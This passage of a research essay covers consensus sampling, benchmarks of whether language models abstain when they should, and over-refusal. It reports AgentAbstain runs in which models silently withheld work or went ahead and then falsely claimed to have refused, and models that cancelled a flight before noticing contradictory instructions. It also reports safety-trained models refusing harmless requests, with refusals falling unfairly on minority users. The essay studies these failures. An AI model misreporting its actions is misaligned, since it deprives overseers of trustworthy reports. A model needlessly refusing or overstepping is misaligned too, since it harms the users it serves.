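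### Unanimous but wrong

Consensus sampling can't correct a mistake that the safe models share. Its guarantee is relative to their average risk, so if they give a harmful response 5% of the time, the bound reaches 100% with 20 rounds.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) shows how common shared mistakes can be, though it tests repeated answers from one model rather than agreement among several. An 8-billion-parameter model answered each multiple-choice question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 746 questions (59%), and the unanimous answer was wrong for 100 of those (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

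Counting votes can't separate these errors from correct answers, because the vote is always eight to nothing. The medical team tried two other signals. The first is whether the eight explanations support each other. The second is whether the majority answer changes when the software finds documents that contradict it, shows them to the model and asks the question again. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The contradicting documents seem to cause the difference, since an instruction alone to play devil's advocate changed none of the answers.

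These signals help only moderately. Given one correct and one wrong unanimous answer from MedQA, a score combining both signals ranks the correct one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wang and colleagues then used calibration questions to set a threshold at which, with high confidence, at most 15% of the answers given would be wrong. The system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. But answering all the unanimous questions would also have met the limit, since 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The system seems to have withheld so many because it had too few calibration questions to establish this with high confidence. With more calibration questions, it answered 89%.

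When the team calibrated on MedQA and a second medical benchmark together, no threshold passed at any limit they tried, because the two sets' error rates differed too much. A developer who pooled harmlessness judgements from several kinds of user could have the same problem.

The study proposes passing the remaining questions to a clinician, along with the contradicting documents and a record of any disagreement. The team hasn't tested whether clinicians find this useful. They cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained in AI literacy. A reviewer who sees the model's doubtful answer first may therefore be a weaker safeguard than the developer expects.

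### Language models often fail to abstain

It would be simpler if the model could detect when it can't answer reliably. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 models, all now superseded, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog from the dose per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, and some models gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state this in their answers.

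Newer models still have trouble abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The model should carry out one task in each pair and decline or ask a question about the other. In one case, models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

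*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that receive an image and an instruction for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object mentioned in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort reduced abstention.

An explicit option to abstain doesn't ensure that a model abstains on the right questions, even if it abstains often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with "I abstain from answering" among the choices. When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and by 11.1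 points for Astra, which had the largest increase.

Prompts and training can change how often models abstain without necessarily making them abstain at the right times. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, an extra line in the prompt made models abstain more, but they still didn't follow the confidence threshold they were given. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered the abstention rates of four small open models by rewriting the answers in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data.

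None of these studies tested requested trade-offs, which may be even harder for a model to judge. An unanswerable question often contains a visible clue, such as a missing weight. "Be 95% helpful" looks as clear as "Be 60% helpful", and the only evidence that the data can't support the first request is in annotation records that the model can't access. The check therefore has to happen outside the model. Liu and colleagues describe such a proposal for agents, in which a checkpoint blocks a doubtful action, then asks the user for clarification, runs a further check or hands over to a person. A similar checkpoint could compare the requested trade-off with the coverage estimate before the model writes anything.

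The software should also write the notice to the user, because models don't always report accurately what they did. In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs where models should have abstained, they held back without clearly saying so. In another 2.6%, they went ahead and then claimed to have refused.

### Whose requests get refused

Too much abstention is also harmful. Liu and colleagues cite two benchmarks, OR-Bench and XSTest, which show that safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. A coverage rule could cause more needless refusals. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, the detector flagged about eight supported requests for every unsupported one. Refusing every flagged request would reduce harm only if answering an unsupported request were more than eight times as harmful as needlessly refusing a supported one. That may be true of questions about toxic gases, but probably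 not of requests for a funnier summary. A warning or an open substitution burdens the user less than a refusal, so either can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong.

A detector can also meet its overall false-alarm target even if most of its refusals fall on one group of users. Suppose 5% of users belong to a group with unusual preferences, such as toxicologists who want full chemical detail, and the detector always gives their requests the highest scores. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate will then flag nearly all of this group's requests and almost nobody else's. The conformal guarantee still holds because the overall rate is 5%, but the system is useless to the group.

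Some of these users may have made requests that the data support. In the linear example, the data covered the requests at both extremes well, and only the balanced one failed. A detector that treats rare weights as poorly covered would wrongly turn away people with minority preferences.

Calibrating separately for each group would keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for toxicologists too, much as the medical system sets separate thresholds for unanimous and disputed answers. But the developer would have to know who belongs to which group and have at least 19 supported requests from each. If the data contain few judgements that reflect what toxicologists want, there may be no supported requests from them to calibrate on. Raising the threshold for them anyway would reduce refusals, but they would receive unreliable answers without a warning.

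When the data really are missing, the lasting solution is to collect judgements from the people whose requests the system can't support. Refusing those requests makes this harder because they never see a response to judge, so the next dataset is likely to have the same gap.
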